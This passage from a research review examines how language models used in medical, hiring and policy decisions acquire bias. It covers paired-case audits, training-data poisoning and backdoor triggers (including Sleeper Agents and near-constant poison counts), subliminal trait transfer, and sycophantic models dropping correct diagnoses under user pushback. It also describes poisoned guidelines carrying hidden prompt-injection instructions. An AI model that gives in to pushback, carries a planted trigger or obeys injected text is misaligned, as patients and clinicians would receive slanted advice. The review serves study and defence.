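If doctors write this way about some groups more than others, a model can pass on the disparity even when the group is not mentioned, and a test that only swaps group labels would miss it.

Tests of the same model can also give different results depending on which cue signals a person's group. Young and Matthews cite work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the cues for a given group had only partly overlapping effects. Both the size and the direction of the bias depended on the cue. An auditor who tests only names therefore can't conclude much about how a model treats a patient whose race is written in the file.

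### Replications that found little

Young and Matthews produced the most thorough null result, in November 2026. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, six cases of acute pain and 50 more that clinicians had written for the earlier Q-Pain dataset. Every case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and either stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name. They expected the names to bring out a bias that stating the identity would suppress. In the main panel, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in the pain rating were all reliably smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

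The result is less firm for opioids. In the first part of the study, which covered four models, the data could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in how often patients got a strong opioid. Gaps of that size would be much larger than any of the hiring effects. The cases were also fairly typical, whereas Tessler and colleagues found their largest gaps in ambiguous cases.

On this test, the choice of model made far more difference to a patient than race did, and that ought to worry a hospital more. The reference patient, a White man, received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Some of this gap may come from differences in software and prompt format.

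Young and Matthews took two precautions that many earlier audits lack. They paired the answers on the sampling seed, a number that sets the model's random draws, so that chance affected both versions as similarly as possible. They also measured the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. One study they cite found that a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns, and in 17.9% for cautions about controlled drugs. Another reported that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Without a noise floor for those models, the lower end of that range could be mostly instability. Such figures also combine changes in both directions.

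Other recent tests also found small effects or none. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their analysis in advance and varied only the name in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports statistically significant but tiny effects across 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale, a difference too small for a dentist to notice. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

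The null result for OpenAI's consumer health tool is much weaker. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 960 answers to 60 cases and found no significant effect of race or sex. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. Given the small numbers, the true gap could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. The largest bias in the hiring audit is well within that range.

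Older reviews give a very different impression. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 93.7% of studies that looked for gender bias in medical models found it. That review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, covers models as old as GPT-3.5, and researchers may also have been slower to publish when they found nothing. The original Q-Pain study found significant differences between groups in the treatment that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended, so its cases offer a rough before-and-after comparison. Models seem to have improved on stated race and sex in standard clinical questions, but their reaction to stigmatizing notes shows that this progress doesn't extend to everything in a file.

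### What a difference between paired cases means

Suppose an audit is large, allows for noise and still finds a gap. People can reasonably disagree about what follows.

One dispute is over whether results from vignettes apply to real patient files. Vignettes are short and tidy, and a language model wrote the ones in the gastroenterology study. A real file contains far more clinical detail, which could weaken the effect of a demographic label, as it did in the dizziness cases. But it also contains more hints about who the patient is and more of other people's opinions, which could strengthen the effect. In Rickman's study, Gemma showed bias on real records, which suggests that bias isn't just a product of artificial cases. For most of the other findings, nobody yet knows whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the measured one.

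Some differences may also be medically justified. Wang and colleagues asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity, with all other conditions equal. In 40 of 42 decisions, the models chose the child from the low-income household. Childhood obesity is linked to low income in many places, so this answer is reasonable for populations but less so for two particular children described as otherwise equal. When one child was rural and the other urban, Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one. Both answers could be right somewhere, since the pattern differs between countries and the prompt didn't specify one.

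An auditor can limit this problem by choosing features that have no plausible bearing on the decision, such as donations to the hospital. For sex, age and ethnicity, a clinician has to judge each difference separately. UCSF CODEX states that the differences Omar and colleagues found did not match what real doctors would recommend, a comparison that a paired test can't provide by itself.

Several models favored people from historically disadvantaged groups, the reverse of what many people expect from a biased model. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation* notes that some ethical theories would support giving these patients priority. A hospital could adopt such a rule, but it would have to do so openly and answer for it. If a model applies the rule without disclosing it, after being told that the patients are equal in every relevant way, the hospital doesn't get to make that choice.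 Post-training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but the audit couldn't separate its effects from those of the original training data. The hiring result might not hold for other occupations, because Arcuschin and colleagues tested only one.

The most serious omission from these tests is probably a human baseline. Most audits compare a model with a perfectly consistent decision-maker, although the people who make these decisions in hospitals and banks are not perfectly consistent. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. If a model used in the same department had a gap of 3 percentage points, its advice might make treatment fairer. The comparison is loose, because the human figures come from real patients who differed in other ways, while the model's would come from matched cases. A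 better study would give the same paired cases to doctors alone, to models, and to doctors who had the model's advice.

Finally, the tested models soon go out of date. The GPT-5 audit covers one version as it was on 8 October 2025, and the developer can change the model without notice while keeping the same name. This limits any claim about AI in general, but it matters less to a hospital or bank testing its own system. A few hundred pairs are cheap to run, so it can repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or settings change.

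## Training experiments: how false or slanted data becomes a lasting fault

A paired-case test can show that a model favours some applicants over others, but not what in its training caused this. In training experiments, researchers test a possible cause by adding known material to a model's training data and comparing the result with a model that had the same training without it. Most of these experiments add false statements, because it is easy to check whether a model repeats one. The evidence is therefore stronger on how models pick up false statements than on how they pick up a preference for one kind of applicant.

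### Bias that nobody planted

Bias can enter through records of past decisions. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case the bank's old loan files. The files record loan officers' decisions, which weren't always right. If the officers were stricter with applicants from one district, a model that learns to match them will be stricter too. It will also score well when the bank tests it on more of its old files, because those contain the same bias. The older care-management program that judged patients' needs by predicted cost had a related flaw.

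Fine-tuning examples can greatly change a model's advice even when nobody intends harm. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several models would recommend vaccination when given notes on hospital patients. Meta's Llama-2 70B recommended it for 8% of patients before fine-tuning on ordinary answers to such notes, and for 87% afterwards. Most doctors would welcome that change, but examples with a quirk would presumably have passed on the quirk too.

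A model learns less about topics that its training text rarely mentions. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) count how often a set of medical terms appears in The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and names of specific drugs were among the rarest. Coverage of patient groups can be just as uneven. If few published cases describe a skin disease on dark skin, a model may treat the usual description as the only one. Sparse coverage may also give a false claim more influence, since fewer true statements compete with it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about languages with little text online in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

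Training text also contains claims that researchers have since debunked. A journal can retract a paper, but copies remain online, as do news reports about it and later papers that cite it. The Pile includes a library of books from before 1919, which may well contain outdated medical advice.

Raters' preferences in post-training can shape a model's advice as well as its style. If raters tend to favour answers that recommend an extra scan, perhaps because such answers sound careful, the model will learn to recommend more scans, even though none of its training data was false.

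Ordinary training data mixes these with everything else, so it is hard to measure how much each contributes to a finished model. Researchers can measure the effect of false text more cleanly by planting it themselves, a method called data poisoning. A model learns from a false sentence the same way regardless of who wrote it or why, even though the term suggests an attacker.

### False medical text

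Alber and colleagues had an OpenAI model write thousands of medical articles containing misinformation. They replaced part of The Pile with these articles and trained language models from scratch on the result. Clinical reviewers then judged passages written by the poisoned models and by a clean one, without knowing which was which.

At the higher levels tested, 0.5% or 1% of the training text was false. The lowest level, tested with vaccine misinformation, replaced 0.001% of the text, or one million of 100 billion tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes a resulting 4.8% increase in harmful content. That increase is small, as was the change to the data, and it does not justify describing the whole model as compromised, as the article's headline does.

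The poisoned models did as well as the clean one on the usual medical benchmarks. These benchmarks can miss errors confined to one topic. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 test questions. If ten of them concerned vaccines and a model got all ten wrong, its score would fall by less than one percentage point.

Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's output instead. GPT-4 breaks each passage into simple statements that link two medical terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 links drawn from the medical literature, and treats a statement as suspect if it finds no match. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. About a fifth of the content it flagged was not harmful, as calculated from that figure and the check's F1 score of 85.7%.

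The check's accuracy depends on the graph. With a different medical database, it recognized only about 11% of true statements. It also tests statements one at a time, so it would not flag advice that sends richer patients for more scans if each statement in that advice were true.

A few months earlier, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024) had planted false facts in a model without touching its training data. They edited about 1.1% of the model's weights and tested the method on 1,025 false medical claims. One edit linked nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to high blood sugar. The model then described the drug as a treatment for high blood sugar in several new contexts, while its general performance stayed the same. This attack alters a finished model, so it matters most to hospitals that download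 open models from public repositories.

Yang and colleagues studied poisoned fine-tuning in a set of models that included large commercial ones. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on ordinary answers to patient notes and other copies on harmful answers. Compared with the ordinary answers, the harmful ones lowered the rate of vaccine recommendations from 99.5% to 20.4%. They raised the rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations from 0.5% to 60.2%, and MRI scans from 45.5% to 97.0%.

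Every model gave more bad advice as the share of harmful examples rose, although for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off at about 75%. Reversing a model's advice took a large number of bad examples, and a hospital that read a random sample of its vendor's data would probably notice them. A smaller share would shift the advice less, but both the bad examples in the data and their effect on the output would be harder to spot.

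Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as similar with and without the harmful examples, and most of them were. But in two of the nine comparisons, all on GPT-4o, the drop was larger than chance would easily explain. The PubMedQA score was 61.2% after the drug training, against 67.7% for the clean copy, and the MedMCQA score was 69.9% after the vaccine training, against 73.6%. Someone with both copies could have noticed these drops, but a hospital with only the poisoned copy would have seen a respectable score.

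### From a false fact to a wrong decision

All these experiments measured what a model says about the poisoned topic. An expert using decision support also needs to know whether a false fact changes decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) built a game to test this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

In one experiment, eight models received further training on short statements about capital cities. For each of 11 countries, the added data included 1,000 statements that named a wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models had the same training, in the same order, but with the true capitals in those statements. Any consistent difference between the two therefore comes from the falsehoods, not the extra training. A related test on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, shows why the controls are needed. Its score on a broad knowledge benchmark fell by 4.4 points after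 the false training, but the truthfully trained control fell almost as far, and the gap between them was only 0.3 points.

In the game, a board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model never sees the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. Tian and Rizoiu chose the groups of cities so that any two cards fit different answers on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the pick. Berlin can beat Paris only if the model's answers fit Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the tie-break favors Berlin.

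They also tested the model on each capital directly, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the true and false endings of a sentence. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true and false training | Correct picks in the game, after true and false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% and 21.3% | 56.5% and 34.4% |
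| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% and 5.6% | 88.7% and 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% and 4.9% | 91.4% and 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% and 6.8% | 84.7% and 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% and 2.8% | 95.8% and 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% and 13.4% | 88.1% and 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% and 2.7% | 99.4% and 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% and 6.4% | 84.2% and 78.9% |

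When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, but in the game, false training raised picks of that capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game tolerates single errors, which explains part of this gap, but not all of it. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer matched the false one 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that the direct test closely resembles the training statements, whereas the game tests the same fact in an unfamiliar form.

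The falsehoods also caused errors that didn't repeat them. Gemma's correct picks fell by 26.4 points, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3. In the other lost games it chose a third city. This can happen when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the card that best fits all of them together may be Madrid. Searching the wrong decisions for Berlin would therefore miss more than half of the added errors.

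When trained on half as many false statements, the two smallest models answered a direct question correctly in 15 of 33 cases, but their decisions still shifted. Tian and Rizoiu counted the boards on which the control picked the true capital and the falsely trained model picked the false one. The smallest model had 63 such boards, 26 of which involved facts it got right when asked directly. The next size up had 18, 12 of which involved such facts. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards at the smallest size and one or two at the next.

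This is because a pass shows only that the true answer is ahead, not by how much. For the facts that passed, the smallest model favoured the true capital by a factor of roughly 100 million per token after truthful training and about 1.2 after false training. Both count as a pass. Once ordinary disagreement between truthful models is subtracted, facts that passed lost 6.1% of their boards to the false capital and facts that failed lost 6.6%. With so few countries, the real difference could be several points either way, but the direct answer still gave little idea of which decisions would go wrong.

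These doses are heavy, with false statements making up about 35% of the training text for the two smallest models at the full dose. The game is good evidence that a model's answers can differ from its decisions, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a model whose training data contained a false claim a few times among trillions of tokens.

### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, but it made up a smaller share of the training text (1.76%). During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges of deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained an open Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or unrelated text.

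The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The models trained on the false posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that didn't mention arson. The claim was most common in briefings, appearing in seven of nine. The three training runs on the false posts produced it in two, five and eight of their 12 answers, so the exact rate is uncertain.

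Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183. Others put the number of people arrested at 13 or 133. A fact-checker who searched for 183 would therefore have missed most of the false briefings. Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts caused the false claim. Passages that described arrests for arson produced the claim in 7 of 12 answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but described the legal position correctly never produced the claim.

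The number mattered for another kind of decision, in which an official acts only if more than 50 or 100 people were charged. The true figure, 24, is below both thresholds. As training continued, the answer 183 fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3. Yet wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86, mostly because the models answered 133 instead. Models trained on unrelated text also got 68 of 96 decisions wrong, so the false posts account for only part of these errors.

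A quiz on facts is therefore a poor way to audit a model's decisions. It can make a model look far worse than it is in use, as when nearly every direct answer was false but most picks in the game were right. It can also miss a shift in the model's decisions, and it covers only the facts the auditor thinks to ask about, in the form the auditor chooses. A hospital would learn more by giving the model whole cases and checking its recommendations. It still couldn't repeat Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, because no vendor supplies a second version of the model trained on true information.

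### What later training removes and what it leaves

A fault introduced early in training can survive later training. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the input, and the behaviour persisted after safety training on clean data. However, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger's team planted the behaviour by fine-tuning on large amounts of bad data after pretraining, which an outsider could seldom do.

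Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied ordinary post-training. A trigger that made the model produce gibberish still worked, even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. A trigger meant to switch off the model's refusal of harmful requests did not work after post-training. The second result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

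Their most relevant result for decision support involved biases that needed no trigger. They planted preferences between products, such as one brand of printer over another, and false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas. After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answer on questions they had not seen in training. Such a preference affects every user who asks about those products.

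Graf and colleagues repeated the product test in 2026 with smaller models and found that post-training removed most of the slant. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest, which had 0.7 and 1.3 billion parameters. At the highest dose of poisoned data, the largest model preferred the planted brand 19 percentage points more often before post-training and 2.6 points more often after it. That remaining effect is about the size of the smallest hiring effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

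Later training can also introduce false facts. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of existing models on plausible misinformation. When at least half of the material about a fact was false, more than 55% of answers flipped from right to wrong, while overall performance held up. Editing the model's internal activations reversed up to 56.8% of the flips. This matters for developers who update a model with recent web text.

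Training on more clean text may not help. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training with material that left out the affected countries, one model's false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers, but in one experiment it badly damaged the models' decisions in a card game. The false training in that experiment had swapped capitals among a set of countries and removed the true statements entirely. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing among eight cards. Models without the false training picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same correction.

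The corrected models answered yes-or-no questions almost at random, saying "true" to about half of them whether or not that was correct. They rarely picked the false capitals, so those errors had not returned. Before the correction, the same models had picked the right card in more than 80% of games, so the correction itself caused the near-random answers.

That result comes from three runs of one small model and may not be typical. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, 82.7% of picks were right after correction. In Llama and Gemma, correction also harmed models that had never seen a false capital, so the poisoning cannot explain that harm. The result is a good reason to retest decisions after a repair, but weak evidence that repairs usually fail. In the bushfire case, giving the model the facts in the prompt worked better. When the prompt explained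 the legal categories correctly, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Filtering false statements out of training data assumes that the fault is visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which it wasn't. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain number sequence, and when they fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, it began to favour owls too.

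Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed to students when the data was computer code instead of numbers. Students of a teacher that produced harmful answers began to produce them too. Neither people nor other models could reliably find the trait by inspecting the data.

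The effect depends on the two models being closely related. A student built on Qwen2.5 did not pick up a preference for owls from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano. Cloud and colleagues conclude that the numbers contain patterns that are specific to one model and have no general meaning. They also prove that if teacher and student start from identical weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

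Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In their best run using the standard Qwen opening instruction in training, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of answers when the test included the same instruction, but in only 13% when it was left out, not far above the 9% of an untrained model.

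This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees the direction of the change but not that it will be big enough to notice. The question remains open for commercial models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same explanation. Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it still matters to companies that use LoRA.

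In decision support, a model would most likely pass on a bias by accident. A vendor might have a model write thousands of sample assessments, remove any that mention ethnicity, and fine-tune the same model on the rest. If the original model had a bias, the fine-tuned one might acquire it from assessments that show no sign of it. Nobody has shown this for a bias about applicants or patients, and a preference for owls is a much simpler trait. The *Nature* version of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

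### How far the results carry over

These experiments show what can happen once false text is in the training data, but they provide very little evidence of how often it gets there. Graf and colleagues come closest, with a simulation of how planted text gets from a web page into a training set. An attempt on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of success, and much of the loss was due to the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Still, 0.13% of the documents in a web crawl is about twice the share that Wikipedia contributes to one open training set. The figure is an estimate of what someone could do, based on one developer's filters, not a count of what anyone has done.

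Researchers also disagree about which sources are safe. Alber and colleagues, in the supplement to their article, consider Wikipedia fairly secure because volunteers police it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could affect up to 0.27% of an open training set, which is more than the share of poisoned data in their own experiments.

Another difficulty is that most of the experiments that poisoned pretraining data used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because training larger ones from scratch is expensive. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that bigger models lose more of a planted slant in post-training. However, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned triggered behaviour more easily than one with 1.5 billion.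 These findings may be compatible, since learning a fault is different from keeping it, and clean post-training may never change a behaviour that appears only with its trigger.

It is unclear whether the effect of bad training data depends on the number of bad documents or on their share of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. The number of bad documents needed to plant a trigger stayed almost the same, at around 250, although they made up a far smaller share of the largest training set. If untriggered slant worked the same way, the huge training sets of commercial models would offer little protection. But training sets usually contain true statements that contradict a slanted claim, and they contain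 nothing that contradicts a secret trigger. It therefore seems more likely that slant depends on the balance between false and true statements, though this experiment didn't test that.

Fine-tuning is the only stage with direct evidence from large commercial models. Yang and colleagues used it to change the advice that GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave. Both models are now old, and the experiments used high shares of harmful examples. The evidence also has a gap for agents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining looked only at what chatbots write, not at the actions agents take.

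Developers could answer some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately include harmless triggers in large training runs, in different amounts, and check which ones still work in the finished model. That would measure how well the triggers persist in the models that experts actually use.

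## Steering experiments: how the context of use shifts a model's advice

A model without flaws from training can still give slanted advice, because its answer depends on all the text it receives with the question. In a hospital, that text may include the operator's standing instructions, the patient's record, documents fetched by a search tool and everything the doctor has typed so far. In a steering experiment, researchers change one of these, keep the facts of the case the same and check whether the advice changes.

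### The user's own hunch

The person asking is the most common source of steering. A doctor who suspects lupus will often say so, and the model may then favour lupus more than the evidence warrants. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy".

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then argued for a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any new symptoms or test results. On average, the wrong diagnosis reached the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one.

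Two current models that many consumers use for free did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But they often switched to a third diagnosis that the patient had not mentioned, so their top diagnosis changed in 29.5% and 41.5% of these conversations. Counting only agreement with the patient would have missed about six in ten of the changes. On exam-style cases, each model's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points.

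When the patient expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease, the top diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations, averaged over the nine models. Much of the models' apparent agreement with the patient may therefore be a reaction to any objection.

Doctors may steer a model more strongly than patients do. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim. When users challenged a correct answer with the false claim, the models abandoned the answer in 5.1% of trials if users said they were laypeople and 9.0% if they said they were physicians. Both rates are lower than in the diagnosis experiment, probably because the questions were more factual and the user objected only once.

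Fabricated sources had opposite effects depending on when the user cited them. Citing them with the original question raised the rate of wrong answers that matched the false claim from 2.0% to 3.1%, while citing them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. This is possibly because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the user's evidence in the second case.

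As a possible remedy, Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions. This cut the rate from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came with the question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when the user pushed back later.

A user can also steer a model without arguing, by giving a slanted account. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, June 2026) reported on simulated patients who believed in a wrong diagnosis and described their illness to fit it. They still mentioned the facts against that diagnosis but gave them less emphasis. Across 1,273 exam cases, each model chose one of four answers after three rounds of conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results for two remedies.

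| Model | Neutral account | Slanted account | Slanted, with a prompt to consider all relevant aspects | Slanted, with o1-mini making the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 65.8 |

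Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts. The most reliable, in the fourth column, recovered only part of the loss. Telling the models to watch for bias in the patient's account made two of them slightly worse.

The model o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was better at these cases, so passing it the transcript looks much more effective, except for GPT-4o. But it raised scores for neutral accounts too, and slanted accounts still scored 5.5 to 14.8 points below neutral ones when it made the final choice. When o1-mini held the whole consultation, the difference was only 2.1 points. Using a better model from the start therefore seems wiser than getting a second opinion on a transcript that a weaker model helped to write. All these models date from 2024, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current products.

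### False and loaded details in the record

A patient's record can steer a model even if the doctor expresses no view. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, in each of 300 cases that physicians had validated. The models elaborated on the fabricated detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to prevent this lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Making the output less random did not significantly help.

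The problem may persist in newer models. Respan, a software vendor, reports that a 2026 follow-up found a rate of 65% for GPT-5, higher than GPT-4o's. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Omar suggests that hospitals use a later collection of false medical claims to test each new model before relying on it.

A reviewer can discover that a test doesn't exist by checking the record, but loaded wording is harder to catch because it may contain nothing false. Huang and colleagues, who found that stigmatizing notes led models towards less intensive treatment, also found that the wording affected treatment advice far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect. Among the four conditions, advice shifted most for fibromyalgia, possibly because no laboratory test confirms it and the model has less hard evidence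 to set against the doubt.

Longer reasoning reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. For each condition, Huang and colleagues took the model that had shown the most bias and set its reasoning effort to the maximum. The benefit shrank as they added more loaded phrases.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) report much higher failure rates in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They built a program that rewrites medical questions, for instance by adding a distracting story, and tries different changes for up to five rounds until the model answers incorrectly. It succeeded on 94% of the questions that the models had first answered correctly. In a separate test, cues meant to trigger a cognitive bias changed the recommendation 81% of the time.

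These are worst-case figures. If five independent attempts each had a 43% chance of making the model fail, at least one would work 94% of the time. A doctor's notes will sometimes contain a distracting story, but nobody rewrites them repeatedly until the model fails. Still, the median model had scored 86% on the original questions, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence of stable advice.

### Analysts that find what they are asked to find

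A policy analyst may give an agent a dataset and ask whether two things are linked. The agent has to decide which records to drop, which factors to adjust for and which statistical method to use. Several choices are usually defensible at each step, so two sound analyses can reach opposite conclusions. This happens to people too. When 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

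Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 such analyses with four models. They used the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and varied only the model and the framing of the request. The framings ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to try different analyses until one supported it.

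The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging framing than under the sceptical one. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. In the diagnosis experiments, by contrast, mild doubt often changed the answer. The difference may be because an agent has to run calculations, and an opinion in the prompt doesn't change their results unless the agent also looks for a different method. An analyst who mentions what she expects to find therefore probably does less damage than one who keeps asking the agent to look again.

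Different models given the same framing also sometimes supported the hypothesis at very different rates, so a government department that switched supplier could reach different conclusions.

Bertran and colleagues also tested a remedy. A separate AI auditor read the full log of each analysis, including the code, and rejected those with clear faults. It rejected 21% to 23% of analyses under the three milder framings and 53% to 57% under the two that asked for support. This narrowed the gap between framings but did not close it, because many of the steered analyses had no faults that the auditor recognised. The researchers recommend publishing the prompts along with the code, and reporting the results of many reasonable analyses instead of one. Reporting many analyses would help an official most, because it would show whether a favourable result is an outlier.

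### Retrieved documents

Many professional tools search a library of guidelines, cases or regulations and add what they find to the prompt. This should reduce invented facts, but it also gives a way to steer the advice to anyone who can alter the library or influence how its documents are ranked.

Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models two versions of a clinical guideline for each of 500 cases and had them pick the more trustworthy one. One version was authentic, and the other had a single harmful change, such as a missing drug warning or a wrong dose. The models picked the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They picked it 61.7% of the time when the change was a missing warning, but only 11.9% of the time when the altered version was marked as out of date.

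The order of the two versions had more influence than their content. The models chose the authentic guideline in 82.3% of decisions when it came first and in 36.7% when it came second, so swapping the order would change the choice in at least 45% of cases. A simple check, which Omar and colleagues did not test, would be to run each comparison in both orders and send the case to a person if the choice changes. This would not catch a model that preferred the altered version in either position.

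Some of the altered guidelines contained a hidden instruction telling the model to prioritize that document, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. The models chose these guidelines in 43.8% of decisions, close to the overall average, so an explicit command was no more effective here than a subtle change to the medical content.

The test was artificial in one respect, because a real library seldom contains both an authentic guideline and a doctored copy. But it may well contain both last year's version and this year's, and old versions aren't always clearly labelled.

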